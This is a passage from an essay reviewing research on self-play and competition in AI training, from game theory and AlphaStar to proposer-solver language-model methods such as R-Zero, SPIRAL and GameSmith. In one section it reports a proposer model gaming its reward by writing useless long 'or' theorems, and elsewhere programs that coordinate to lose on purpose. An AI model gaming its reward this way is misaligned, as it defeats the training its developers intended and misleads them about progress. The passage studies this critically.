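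Training the student only to copy the written explanations worked much less well. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate to only 20%, and the share of its moves that were legal fell from 65% to 35%.

The gains from search also need confirming with more games. Most of the win rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be if each came from about 20 games. A difference of ten percentage points would then be two games. Some of the test games also had familiar elements. One was a version of Othello, and several were won by making a line of three, as in Tic-Tac-Chess.

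Molfetta and colleagues also checked the student's reasoning. They had another language model, GPT-5.6, read it and identify the positions the student considered and the move it settled on. They then used an expert's search to rate that move. The student tended to win when its moves had high ratings and matched the search's first choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, could also win with highly rated moves that were not the search's first choice.

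The student's successful moves therefore resembled those of a planner. The student might have found them by comparing consequences, or it might have learned which moves usually look good and written a justification to match. To tell the difference, researchers could change a position in its written reasoning and see whether its move changed too, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's routes.

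## Does improvement through competition continue or stall?

Whether an agent learns plans or habits, it can keep improving only if its rivals keep giving it something new to learn. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent can keep winning without improving. Suppose a developer trains each new version of a player to beat the version before it. Version 1 always plays rock, so version 2 learns paper and version 3 learns scissors. Version 4 goes back to rock, and the cycle repeats. Version 301 also plays rock, so it is no better than version 1, even though each new version beat the one before it.

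Most games also reward skill. Imagine a game in which a player's payoff is its lead in skill plus 1, 0 or −1 from rock-paper-scissors. Each new version switches to the style that beats the last one, and also gains 0.1 in skill. It then does as follows against the three versions before it:

| Opponent | Lead in skill | Result from style | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last version | 0.1 | +1 | 1.1 |
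| Two versions back | 0.2 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Three versions back | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The new version is the most skilled player so far, but it loses to the versions two, five and eight back. It beats every version older than those.

The latest match alone looks much the same whether the players are getting better or worse. The new version wins it by 1.1, but would have won by 1 if skill had stayed the same and by 0.9 if skill had fallen by 0.1 with each version. The average margin over all three matches is more informative. It is 0.2, which equals the new version's average lead in skill, because the three opponents each play a different style and the effects of style cancel out.

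### Skill and cycles in real games

Skill and style add up neatly here because the example was built that way, but real games have the same two parts. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any two-player zero-sum game divides like this, as long as both players have the same options:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

Here φ(v, w) is agent v's payoff against agent w, and f is a rating of skill. The cyclic part, c, averages to zero for each agent over all its possible opponents, so an agent whose style gives it an advantage against some opponents has a disadvantage against others.

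Self-play works well in a game with no cyclic part, because an agent that beats its latest rival also beats every agent that rival could beat. If a game has no skill part, no agent is better overall than any other. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of the disc game, where each agent is a point on a disc and beats any agent less than half a turn ahead of it anticlockwise. A learner can always beat its latest rival by moving to a point just behind it, and can circle the disc this way forever.

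Researchers can't calculate f exactly for a real game because that would require averaging over every possible agent. They have only the agents they have trained, and that sample can be misleading. If it contains only rock and paper, paper looks like the better player until someone adds scissors.

Real games seem to share a structure, which *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares to a spinning top. The top's height represents skill, and its width represents the number of styles that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone. It is wide in the middle, where one chess opening may do well against some openings and badly against others. It narrows again towards perfect play, where style matters less.

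The researchers found this shape in nine games, including Connect Four, Go on a tiny board and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they built about 1,000 players from search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in records of more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Cycles were strongest among players with mid-range ratings.

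The middle of the spinning top can be very wide. Programs could use their opening moves to send each other an identity number in code. Each pair would then look up in a table which of them should win, and the other would lose on purpose. If each program can send n bits before the outcome is settled, the table can arrange about 2ⁿ programs in a single cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues used this method to find that a cycle could contain 47 programs in noughts and crosses and at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in Go. Nobody would normally play like this, so an agent in training may never meet most of these cycles.

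The width determines how many different opponents an agent needs. Suppose a game has five levels of skill, with 3, 40, 200, 30 and 2 styles from weakest to strongest, and every player beats everyone at the levels below. A trainer keeps a fixed number of opponents and repeatedly replaces one with a newcomer that beats them all. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that this always leads to the top level if the pool is large enough to hold every style at the widest level it must pass through. Starting from the bottom takes 200 opponents, but starting from the fourth level takes only 30. Training a network to imitate competent people first can therefore reduce the number of opponents it needs, because the network then starts above the widest level.

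They also tested the effect of pool size. They started each pool with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with a player that beat the pool on average. Small pools got stuck in cycles, and larger ones improved for a while before getting stuck too. Beyond a critical size, nearly all pools reached the strongest players, except in the disc game, where no pool was large enough. The test shows that variety can prevent a stall, but the procedure picked each new player from a ready-made list, whereas a real learner also has to discover the better players.

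The narrow top fits the claim by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues that zero-sum contests offer less to learn as players improve.

### Keeping old opponents and adding new ones

The simplest remedy for cycling is to store old versions and keep playing against them, as Bansal and colleagues did with their simulated wrestlers. A more systematic method, policy-space response oracles, comes from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017):

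1. Start with a policy that moves at random.
2. Play all the policies collected so far against one another and record the results in a table.
3. Use the table to decide how often each policy should appear as an opponent.
4. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

If step 3 gives all the weight to the newest policy, the process becomes the endless chase in rock-paper-scissors. A better choice is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a mixture that no policy in the collection can beat on average. For the first three versions in the example with skill, the mixture is 11 of every 30 games against version 1, 8 against version 2 and 11 against version 3. Each of those versions averages zero against it. A newcomer earns only the amount by which its skill exceeds that of the old version with the same style, so it gains nothing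 by changing style alone.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested this method on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide 10 coins among three areas and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. With the same amount of training, responding to the mixture did much better than self-play. A variant that trained agents only against opponents they already beat or tied did better still. It builds on each agent's strengths, which keeps their styles distinct. Training against opponents they lost to would have made the agents more alike, just as rock improves against paper by becoming more like scissors.

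Part of self-play's disadvantage came from the scoring, which compared its final agent with the other methods' whole collections. When the researchers kept every version self-play produced, it slightly outperformed the ordinary mixture method in Blotto, though it still came last in a second game. Keeping old versions was therefore useful in itself. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) stresses that variety matters too, because a method that fails to find different kinds of policies gets trapped in cycles that an opponent can easily exploit.

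AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that learned StarCraft II, used a league of agents to find such weaknesses during training. Its networks first imitated human games. The main agents then played against themselves and stored members of the league, with more games against those that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained either to beat the current main agents or to find weaknesses across the whole league. The league kept frozen copies of all these agents, so the main agents had to learn to counter new strategies without forgetting how to counter old ones.

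In 2019 AlphaStar, which trained in a league of competing agents, reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II, above 99.8% of ranked human players. The league included exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in other agents. Czarnecki and colleagues see them as a way to cover more of the styles near the main agents' current level. But AlphaStar started from human play, which was already fairly skilled, so its success doesn't show that a league starting from random play could have got through the middle skill levels, where the variety of styles is greatest.

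A large pool of opponents can still have gaps. KataGo played millions of games against versions of itself without learning to handle the encircling attack that later beat it. Exploiters, which are opponents trained to find weaknesses, make such gaps less likely, but they can miss some too.

### Changing the world along with the rivals

Agents eventually run out of things to learn in a simple game, even with a perfect league of opponents. Some researchers therefore change the environment as well as the opponents.

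In 2021, DeepMind introduced XLand, which created tasks by combining a 3D landscape, a goal for each player and a set of other players. One player might have to keep a purple cube in sight while another tried to hide it. Software generated tasks at random and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent, so the selection changed as the agent improved. DeepMind also trained several agents at once and used the better ones to help train the next generation.

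In this arrangement the world can become harder even when the rivals stop improving, and the rivals can make an old landscape difficult again. But the world and the rivals changed together, so we can't tell from the agents' progress how much the rivals contributed. XLand also built its tasks from a fixed set of objects and rules, so it is open to Jiang and colleagues' objection that a simulator with fixed features can't supply useful new tasks indefinitely.

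A second approach, as in the teacher-student game that Jiang and colleagues discuss, uses an adversary to design the student's world and rewards it with the student's regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the student's score. Nobody knows the best possible score in a newly generated maze, so nobody can calculate the regret exactly. PAIRED, a method from 2020, trains a second student and uses its score in place of the best possible one.

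The estimate can fail when both students have the same weakness. Suppose a maze has a shortcut that neither has learned to use. Both score 4, so the designer gets no reward, and training moves on to other mazes even though there was still something to learn from this one. Adding rivals doesn't remove this problem if they all learn in the same way.

### Programs that compete at capture the flag

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, tested whether opponents that keep changing work better than fixed ones. The competitors are Python programs of 500 to 1,700 lines that each steer three boats in a game of capture the flag. A language model rewrites a program, the new version plays a set of opponents, and the more successful programs become the starting points for further rewriting. No neural network is trained during the process.

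Their method, FAMOU, starts from four handwritten strategies and runs for 400 rounds. It has three special features:

- Each new champion joins the pool of opponents.
- The opponent that gives the champion the most trouble counts double.
- Promising programs play 20 games against each opponent, because scores from the usual three games had almost no correlation with scores from longer tests.

The researchers compared FAMOU with two similar methods, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which used fixed opponents. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, FAMOU's programs won 61.7% of their games against five opponents they had never met, compared with 34.2% for ShinkaEvolve and 31.2% for OpenEvolve. Against opponents from training, ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU (78.0% to 74.3%), so its programs seem to have specialized in beating a fixed set of opponents. The other methods mostly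 stopped improving after 240 to 280 rounds, while FAMOU was still improving at 400.

These figures are averages of three runs per method. However, FAMOU used more computing power than the other methods and differed from them in several ways. To isolate the effect of each feature, the researchers removed the features one at a time, using a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combined wins and winning margins, the full method scored 0.521. It scored 0.450 when champions no longer joined the opponents, and 0.385 without the longer tests.

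The researchers ran each of these reduced versions only once. Performance was 0.071 lower without adapting opponents, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.108 across the three runs of the full method, and a statistical test gave p = 0.084. Adapting rivals may have helped, but a drop this size could also be chance. The evidence that measuring performance properly helped is stronger, although it also comes from a single run.

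### When one model writes problems for another

Proposer-solver training applies a similar idea to language models, but the proposer is only partly a rival. In one version, its reward for each problem it writes is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so it gets 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts. The two compete because the proposer's reward falls as the solver gets better at the problem. But the proposer gets nothing if the solver never succeeds, so, like a teacher, it also has to write problems that the solver can manage.

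Such training usually helps for a while and then levels off, even though the solver should always have suitable problems to practise on. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trace this to proposers that learn to earn rewards with useless problems. They studied formal proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer increasingly wrote theorems with long conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or", which gave the solver little relevant practice. More than 80% of the proposer's problems eventually had such "or" conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the problems the researchers wanted solved.

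In their remedy, the proposer sees a target problem that the solver hasn't yet solved and writes a simpler, related one. A third role, the guide, scores the new problem for relevance and clarity. The guide is a copy of the original model, trained slightly to answer in the right format and then left unchanged. The proposer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by the reward for difficulty, so a convoluted problem earns little even if its difficulty is right.

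With this method, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, solved more problems than the 671-billion-weight version. The comparison is narrower than it sounds:

- Both models faced the same 3,323 theorems, but the small model trained on them.
- By the time it overtook the large model, its training had used 6.3 million generations, or about 1,900 for each theorem, including work on practice problems.
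- The small model got credit for every theorem it had ever solved during training, while the large one had four attempts at each.

The result shows that a small model can gradually solve a fixed list of hard problems if it practises for long enough, but not that it would do better on theorems it had never seen.

Comparing the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems is a better way to judge it. Ordinary training never solved 1,346 of the theorems, and the new method had solved nearly 10% of those after 8 million generations.

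Most of this gain came from showing the proposer the unsolved theorems. The method still clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning without the guide. Its estimated long-run success rate was 65.5% without the guide and 67.1% with it. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, and the guide's benefit is only slightly larger. When they removed both the guide and the link to unsolved theorems, the method did no better than ordinary training. A fixed proposer also helped less than one that learned, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the fixed one wrote.

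The solver can cause a stall too. Under one common training rule, its answers became so uniform that it either solved a problem every time or never did. Neither result gave the proposer a reward, so it stopped learning. Switching to a rule that kept the solver's answers varied fixed this.

### Questions that only look new

Proposers can also repeat questions undetected. In a popular method called R-Zero, the proposer loses reward if its questions resemble others in the same batch, but the method doesn't check earlier batches. It also compares wording, so a question about the legs of chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about the wheels of cars and bicycles, although both require the same calculation.

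Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that the penalty for repetition fell during training while actual repetition rose, both within rounds and between them. This is much like the cycling in rock-paper-scissors, and the remedy is similar to keeping old opponents. Their method stores questions from all earlier rounds, translates each into a short program that would solve it, and compares the programs. It also mixes some old questions into the solver's training.

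Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, initially averaged 42.6% on seven mathematics tests. R-Zero raised this to 49.1% over three rounds, but usually stalled or got worse after that. R-Diverse reached 50.7% after three rounds and 52.6% after five.

However, five rounds is a short test. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six self-training methods, including R-Diverse, for 15 rounds, and all six improved, levelled off and then declined. The decline seems to come from repeatedly training a model on its own output. It isn't specific to rivalry, because some of the six methods have no proposer.

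They propose an early warning called learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model to predict the text of that round's questions and answers. They then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict:

C = average difficulty of the new round − average difficulty of the previous round

When C is close to zero, the new round contains little that was not in the previous one. In an R-Zero run, C reached zero in round 3. The solver's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems it could solve within eight attempts also fell, from 75.4% to 55.6%, so it had lost the ability to solve many problems altogether.

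Stopping once C had stayed low for two rounds avoided most of this decline. The full method, which also gives more weight to unfamiliar text, averaged 53.6% on the seven tests, about one point above R-Diverse. But C measures novelty rather than usefulness, so a proposer that generated increasingly strange theorems could keep C high without improving the solver.

### Where there is a real ceiling

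Changing the method while keeping the task the same can show whether the method caused a stall. Larger pools got past cycles that had trapped smaller ones, and a memory of old questions let R-Diverse keep improving after R-Zero had stopped. In both cases, the stall came from a flaw in the method. Stopping early, by contrast, prevents a decline but gives the solver nothing more to learn.

Some games limit how much players can improve. More variety cannot make two perfect players of noughts and crosses any better, and the disc game has no skill to gain.

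A system that grades its own answers faces another kind of limit. R-Zero has no answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, training reinforces that answer and discourages any right answers among the other three. A better proposer can't correct this, because the error is in the grading.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that self-improvement is strongest where results are easiest to verify. They rank formal proof checkers highest and a model's unaided judgement of its own work lowest. This is a broad pattern rather than a measured effect, because the papers differ in many ways besides how results are checked, and leading companies publish only some of their methods. The pattern fits Wang and colleagues' 15-round experiment. When their loop ran out of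 new information, adding problems from outside raised the average on the mathematics tests by a further 2.1 points.

A reliable checker still can't guarantee endless progress. It can detect a wrong proof, but someone or something has to supply a theorem worth proving next. The theorem-proving experiment comes closest to testing how long a proposer can do that. The researchers fitted a curve to the results and estimated a long-run success rate of 67.1%, which suggests that about a third of the theorems would remain unsolved. However, they used a curve that always levels off, so the estimate assumes that progress has a limit and can't establish that it does.

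## Do skills learned against rivals carry over to other tasks?

For premise 7 of the argument for competition to hold, what a system learns against rivals has to help with work outside the contest. Getting better at the practised task, such as proving theorems, is not enough. Game-playing agents gave this premise little support. The hide-and-seek agents, for instance, gained no advantage at building a shelter from the same kinds of boxes. Language models are a more promising test because they use text both to play games and to solve mathematics problems. A model that learns to weigh up a bet in words might weigh up an exam question in the same way.

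### One model on both sides of the table

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained small language models on three two-player games and gave them no mathematics problems to practise on:

- **Tic-Tac-Toe**, or noughts and crosses.
- **Kuhn Poker**, which has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card, the third stays hidden, and the players bet on who has the higher card.
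- **Simple Negotiation**, in which two players swap wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. They value the goods differently, so some swaps benefit both.

One network plays both sides, and its prompt specifies which player it is. It writes out its reasoning before each move. The only reward comes at the end of the game and is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw.

Training then makes the text that each player wrote more or less likely, in proportion to

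A = R − b

where R is the player's result and b is a running average of past results for that game and that player's position. After each game, b becomes 0.95b + 0.05R. Suppose the first player in Tic-Tac-Toe has averaged 0.2 and the second −0.2. If the first player wins, its text gets a credit of 0.8 and the second player's gets −0.8. If the second player wins, the credits are 1.2 and −1.2, because winning from the worse position is more informative.

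Without these separate averages, a model gets full credit for wins that came from moving first. The updates become noisier, and the two players' updates push the same network in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues attribute "thinking collapse" to this noise. When they removed the averages, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its move, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150 of training. Because the reward depended only on who won, competition could destroy the reasoning skill that was supposed to carry over to other tasks.

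### Better scores outside the games

With the averages in place, the model improved on tests unrelated to the games. The tests were six sets of mathematics problems, one set of graduate-level science questions and one set covering many academic subjects. Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, averaged 34.0% before the games and 44.5% afterwards.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. This raised its average to only 39.7%, and roughly doubling the number of games didn't help. Repeating the main experiment with three random seeds gave almost the same averages, so the gap between self-play and imitation is unlikely to be luck.

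Self-play also prepared the model better than imitation did for harder versions of the games, which had a larger board, more cards or more goods to trade. The self-play model won 36.1% of these games, and the imitator won 18.4%. The gap was much smaller on the original versions, where the self-play model won 47.1% and the imitator 39.1%, so the imitator's skill was more closely tied to the exact games it had seen.

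Liu and colleagues also tested whether the opponent needs to adapt. They trained the model on Kuhn Poker alone, against either itself or another language model that never changed:

| Training on Kuhn Poker | Average on the eight tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitating a larger model | 37.4 |
| Playing a fixed Mistral model | 29.6 |
| Playing a fixed Gemini model | 33.4 |
| Playing itself | 43.4 |

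In a separate record of progress against the fixed Gemini model, the learner's win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. It clearly got better at beating Gemini, but the table shows no benefit outside the game. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit Gemini's weaknesses, whereas self-play kept the challenge steady by holding the win rate near 50%.

This is the closest the experiment comes to testing rivalry, but the opponents differed in more than their ability to adapt. The Gemini model was far too strong at first, so the learner began by losing almost every game. The learner also wrote both players' moves in self-play but only one side's against Gemini. Training against either fixed opponent left the model worse than no training, which suggests that something besides the lack of fresh challenges was damaging its reasoning. A frozen copy of the learner would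 have been a fairer fixed opponent, because the two would have started out equal.

To look for signs of what had carried over, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4.1, label the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the answers. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the answers, which makes sense because few mathematics problems involve a gamble.

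Similar percentages don't prove that the habit came from poker, since working through cases is common in mathematics. The paper's detailed example is also weak evidence, because the question has three parts and the trained model labels them "Case 1", "Case 2" and "Case 3".

### A larger supply of games

Three simple games don't provide much variety, so *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to invent more. The model wrote each game's rules and then its code, starting from one of three templates based on SPIRAL's games. In one board game, players capture a stone by trapping it between two of their own. In a card game, the hand with the higher middle card wins.

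The templates contain fixed code for giving rewards and hiding information, so GPT-5 couldn't alter those parts. Software then tested each game by playing it twice from the same random starting point and comparing the results. For example:

- Changing the symbols on the board must not change who wins.
- Changing a rule must change at least one result or, if the rule concerns legal moves, the moves available.
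- Changing the opponent's hidden cards must not change what a player sees before they are revealed.
- Two simple programs that each try to maximise their own score must produce a winner in at least a quarter of their games.

Next, a model from a different family, Qwen3-32B, wrote its own version of the game from the same rules, and the software rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different results. The researchers then planted 30 faulty games, and the tests caught all of them. Three of these games recorded the loser as the winner, which would have trained a model to lose, and only the comparison with the second version exposed the mistake.

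GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 26 of these are in the final collection. Together with SPIRAL's three, they form 29 families of games, which the researchers expanded to 336 variants by changing the rules, size or symbols.

In the first stage of training, Qwen3-32B plays the games against itself, and the smaller model learns to imitate its reasoning and moves. In the second stage, the smaller model plays against itself and learns from the results, as in SPIRAL.

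With so many variants, most come up only a few times, so a separate running average for each would be unreliable. GameSmith therefore compares a player's result with

b = (Kȳ + κm) / (K + κ)

where ȳ is the average of K other recent results from the same game and position, and m is a prediction based on the game's rules and size. The number κ sets how much the prediction counts. In the main experiment, K and κ are usually both 4, so the two get equal weight. If the four other results average 0.5 and the prediction is −0.1, b is 0.2 and a win earns a credit of 0.8. The method also subtracts half of a rough score for the player's position before each move. If that score is 0.6, the credit falls to 0.5, because the player was already ahead.

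### How much came from competing

Li and colleagues tested the models on 13 sets of questions, covering mathematics, general knowledge, logic puzzles and keeping track of objects. They also tried imitation on two other kinds of material, with the same teacher and the same amount of text. One was SPIRAL's three games, and the other was non-game problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics that the teacher had answered correctly. The table gives average scores in per cent.

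| Model | At the start | Imitation, no games | Imitation, SPIRAL's games | Imitation, GameSmith's games | GameSmith after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points in total, with 17.0 points (88%) from imitation and 2.4 from its own self-play. During imitation, the model had no opponent. It was trained on records of a contest between two copies of a teacher model that wasn't learning.

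Most of the benefit of imitation came from non-game problems, which alone raised the score by 15.3 points. Adding GameSmith's games raised it by only 1.7 more. The games still have a practical advantage because they needed no answer key, while the non-game problems came from eight datasets with known answers.

The non-game problems raised Mistral-Nemo's score to 53.7%, well above the 48.8% it reached with GameSmith's games and self-play combined. Imitating SPIRAL's games made it slightly worse. Game skills evidently don't carry over equally well in every model.

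The 2.4-point gain from self-play may also be slightly overstated, because the self-play scores come from selected checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), while the imitation scores come from the end of training. But Qwen3-4B-Base stayed above its starting score at every checkpoint tested, so some of the gain is probably real. The gain depended on the new way of calculating credit; SPIRAL's method added only 0.2 points on the same games.

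About 1.5 of the 2.4 points came from the three sets of logic puzzles, where the average score rose by 6.5 points. These puzzles, much like the games, involve step-by-step deduction from stated rules, so skills seem to have carried over best to tasks that resembled the games.

Self-play also took far more processor time than imitation. The 12 self-play runs used about 9,100 hours, or roughly 760 each, compared with about 23 for the average imitation run. The imitation figure excludes the time needed to create the teacher, which already existed.

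Variety had a clearer effect. With the number of recorded games held constant, drawing them from 23 families instead of 4 raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score after imitation from 59.1% to 63.5%. With all 29 families, using more than about 1,000 recorded games hardly helped. This supports the claim that a learner needs many kinds of challenge. But the variety came from GPT-5, which designed the games, so having a model design them is also a way around the "problem problem" that doesn't rely on rivals.

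Variety in the games also helped limit draws. By the end of self-play, 25% to 31% of matches in SPIRAL's three games ended in draws, compared with about 5% to 15% in GameSmith's games.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Self-play beat imitation by almost five points in the SPIRAL experiment, whereas imitation accounted for nearly all of the gain in GameSmith. These results are easier to reconcile than they look.

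SPIRAL compared self-play with imitation, starting both from the same untrained model. GameSmith used self-play after imitation, which had already taught the model most of the easy lessons. When GameSmith ran SPIRAL's form of self-play on the same three games after imitation, it added just 1.9 points, compared with 10.5 in the original experiment, which had no imitation stage. Self-play may be a good way to learn these lessons but add little once a model has learned them from a teacher.

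The two teams also got very different results from imitation. With SPIRAL's three games and the same teacher, imitation added 5.7 points in SPIRAL's experiment and 15.1 in GameSmith's. The difference must therefore come from the training procedure or the tests. GameSmith's model, for example, went through its training material eight times. SPIRAL may have made self-play look better by comparing it with a weak form of imitation.

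SPIRAL's final score of 44.5% and GameSmith's 64.9% are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of tests. The same untrained model scored 34.0% on one set and 45.5% on the other. Six of GameSmith's 13 tests are logic and tracking puzzles, on which trained models often score above 80%, while SPIRAL's eight tests include no such puzzles. Even on MATH-500, which both sets include, the untrained model scored 73.4% in one experiment and 63.2% in the other.

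### Other explanations for the gains

A base model, trained only to predict text, may be able to solve a problem and still fail a test because it rambles or puts the answer in the wrong place. Training on games could fix these faults and raise its test scores without improving its reasoning.

In SPIRAL, a model trained on one game got better at another, probably because it had learned something basic, such as how to make a valid move. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its Tic-Tac-Toe games against a stronger model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. It is hard to play worse than random except by making illegal moves or giving unreadable answers. In a dice game that was not part of training, the untrained model won 0.2% of its games. After training on any one of SPIRAL's three games, it won at least 97%, even though a game like Tic-Tac-Toe is unlikely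 to teach much about dice.

GameSmith tested whether learning the answer format alone could explain the gains by having the model imitate the teacher's moves with the reasoning removed. The model's score fell from 45.5% to 28.8%, and it began almost every reply with its answer, so the format alone can't explain the gains. But the test doesn't rule out that the model already knew the mathematics and learned from the games to write out some reasoning and then give a clear answer. The non-game problems would teach that too, which may be why they worked nearly as well.

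Longer reasoning probably doesn't explain SPIRAL's gains. Models often do better when they write more before answering, but during SPIRAL's training the average reasoning per move fell by half, from 4,061 tokens (pieces of text) to 2,032. However, the paper doesn't give the corresponding lengths for the mathematics tests. It is harder to judge whether longer reasoning explains GameSmith's results, because the student model copied a larger model's reasoning, whether long or short.

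More troublingly, almost any reinforcement learning might have helped. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that some models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-Math models but mostly absent in Llama and OLMo models. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, but training on them can strengthen useful habits it already has. SPIRAL and GameSmith both rely heavily on Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5.

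Liu and colleagues reply that training against random opponents made their model collapse, and that fixed opponents helped much less than self-play. This shows that their kind of training doesn't raise scores automatically. But good moves still win more often against a random player, so the reward in those games wasn't random. A direct test of random rewards would let the model play itself as usual and toss a coin to decide which player gets the reward.

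Results from other model families provide some evidence of transfer. In SPIRAL, Octothinker-8B-Base, which is built on Llama, gained 8.0 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0. In GameSmith, self-play added 0.9 points for Mistral-Nemo and 0.3 for GLM-4, compared with 2.4 and 2.8 for the two Qwen models. Qwen's larger gains look at first like the pattern in *Spurious Rewards*, where Qwen also benefited most.

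Earlier training explains the pattern better. The models that gained least had already learned to follow instructions, and Octothinker, which hadn't, gained almost as much as Qwen. An instruction-trained version of Qwen3-4B gained only about two points from SPIRAL, compared with 10.5 for the base version. Much of what self-play taught the base models may therefore be what ordinary instruction training teaches.

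### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the win

Winning doesn't distinguish between reasoning that works only in the game and reasoning that would work elsewhere. A poker player can fold because a jack is the lowest card, or because it has compared the expected values of folding and calling. Both earn the same reward, but only the second approach is of much use in mathematics. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore added a judge to SPIRAL's three games. GPT-4 reads the reasoning and the training credit becomes

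Aφ + 0.2ψ

Here A is SPIRAL's usual credit, φ measures how general the reasoning is on a scale from 0 to 1, and ψ measures how sensibly it develops from turn to turn on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a win has a usual credit of 0.8. If the reasoning is fully general and develops well, the credit rises to 1.0. If it applies only to the game and gets worse as it goes on, the credit falls to −0.2.

The formula multiplies losses as well as wins by φ. As an awkward side effect, a losing player who reasons in general terms gets a larger penalty than one who relies on tricks.

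After training with the judge, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 60% on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, up from 50% before training. When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL with its official code, it scored 45%, whereas the original experiment reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The original figures are probably more reliable, because they averaged 32 attempts at each question and a difference of five percentage points is just two questions. On another test, Minerva Math, the rerun scored 42.3%, close to the original 42.6%.

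The judge's apparent benefit on the hardest problems is just as uncertain. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 20%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain is three more correct answers. If the benefit is real, it came from GPT-4's opinion of the reasoning and not from the rivals, which were the same as in SPIRAL. That would fit Jiang and colleagues' point that a contest can keep supplying challenges without steering the learner towards anything useful.

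### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an adapting rival, though SPIRAL comes closest. Besides training with self-play and against fixed opponents, it trained a version of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with known answers and no opponent. That version averaged 46.0% on the eight tests, compared with 44.5% for self-play alone. Adding self-play afterwards raised its average to 47.9%. But six of the eight tests are in mathematics, which favours a model that practised it.

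GameSmith lacks a similar comparison. Without a model that did reinforcement learning on the non-game problems, we can't tell whether the last 2.4 points required competition or just more practice. Li and colleagues argue that those problems have no further use after imitation, whereas the games can supply rewards for self-play. But problems with known answers can supply rewards too, as DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero showed.

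A better experiment would begin with a single model that had already learned from a teacher how to reason and answer clearly. The researchers would make three copies and train each on GameSmith's games in a different way:

- **Adapting opponent:** The model plays its current self.
- **Fixed opponent:** It plays a frozen copy of the starting model, so the two are equally strong at first.
- **No opponent:** It gets positions from the same games as puzzles, and a search program scores its chosen move.

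All three copies would use the same total computing power, including the power used to run opponents and score moves. They would learn from the same number of moves and practice going first and second equally often. The researchers would decide in advance which checkpoint to test. A fourth copy would play itself for rewards decided by coin toss, to show how much improvement comes from training alone.

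The tests should include logic puzzles and tasks far from the games, such as writing software or planning a project. If the first model did best on those tasks, that would be good evidence that adapting rivals build general skills. If the first two did equally well and beat the third, competition would matter but the opponent wouldn't need to adapt. If all three did equally well and beat the coin-toss model, the benefit would come from practising the games, and rivals would be just one way to get that practice.

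The experiment would need several runs of each kind, because the effect of self-play after imitation may be two points or less, and averages from repeated runs in SPIRAL varied by about half a point.

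## Did competition produce intelligence in animals and humans?

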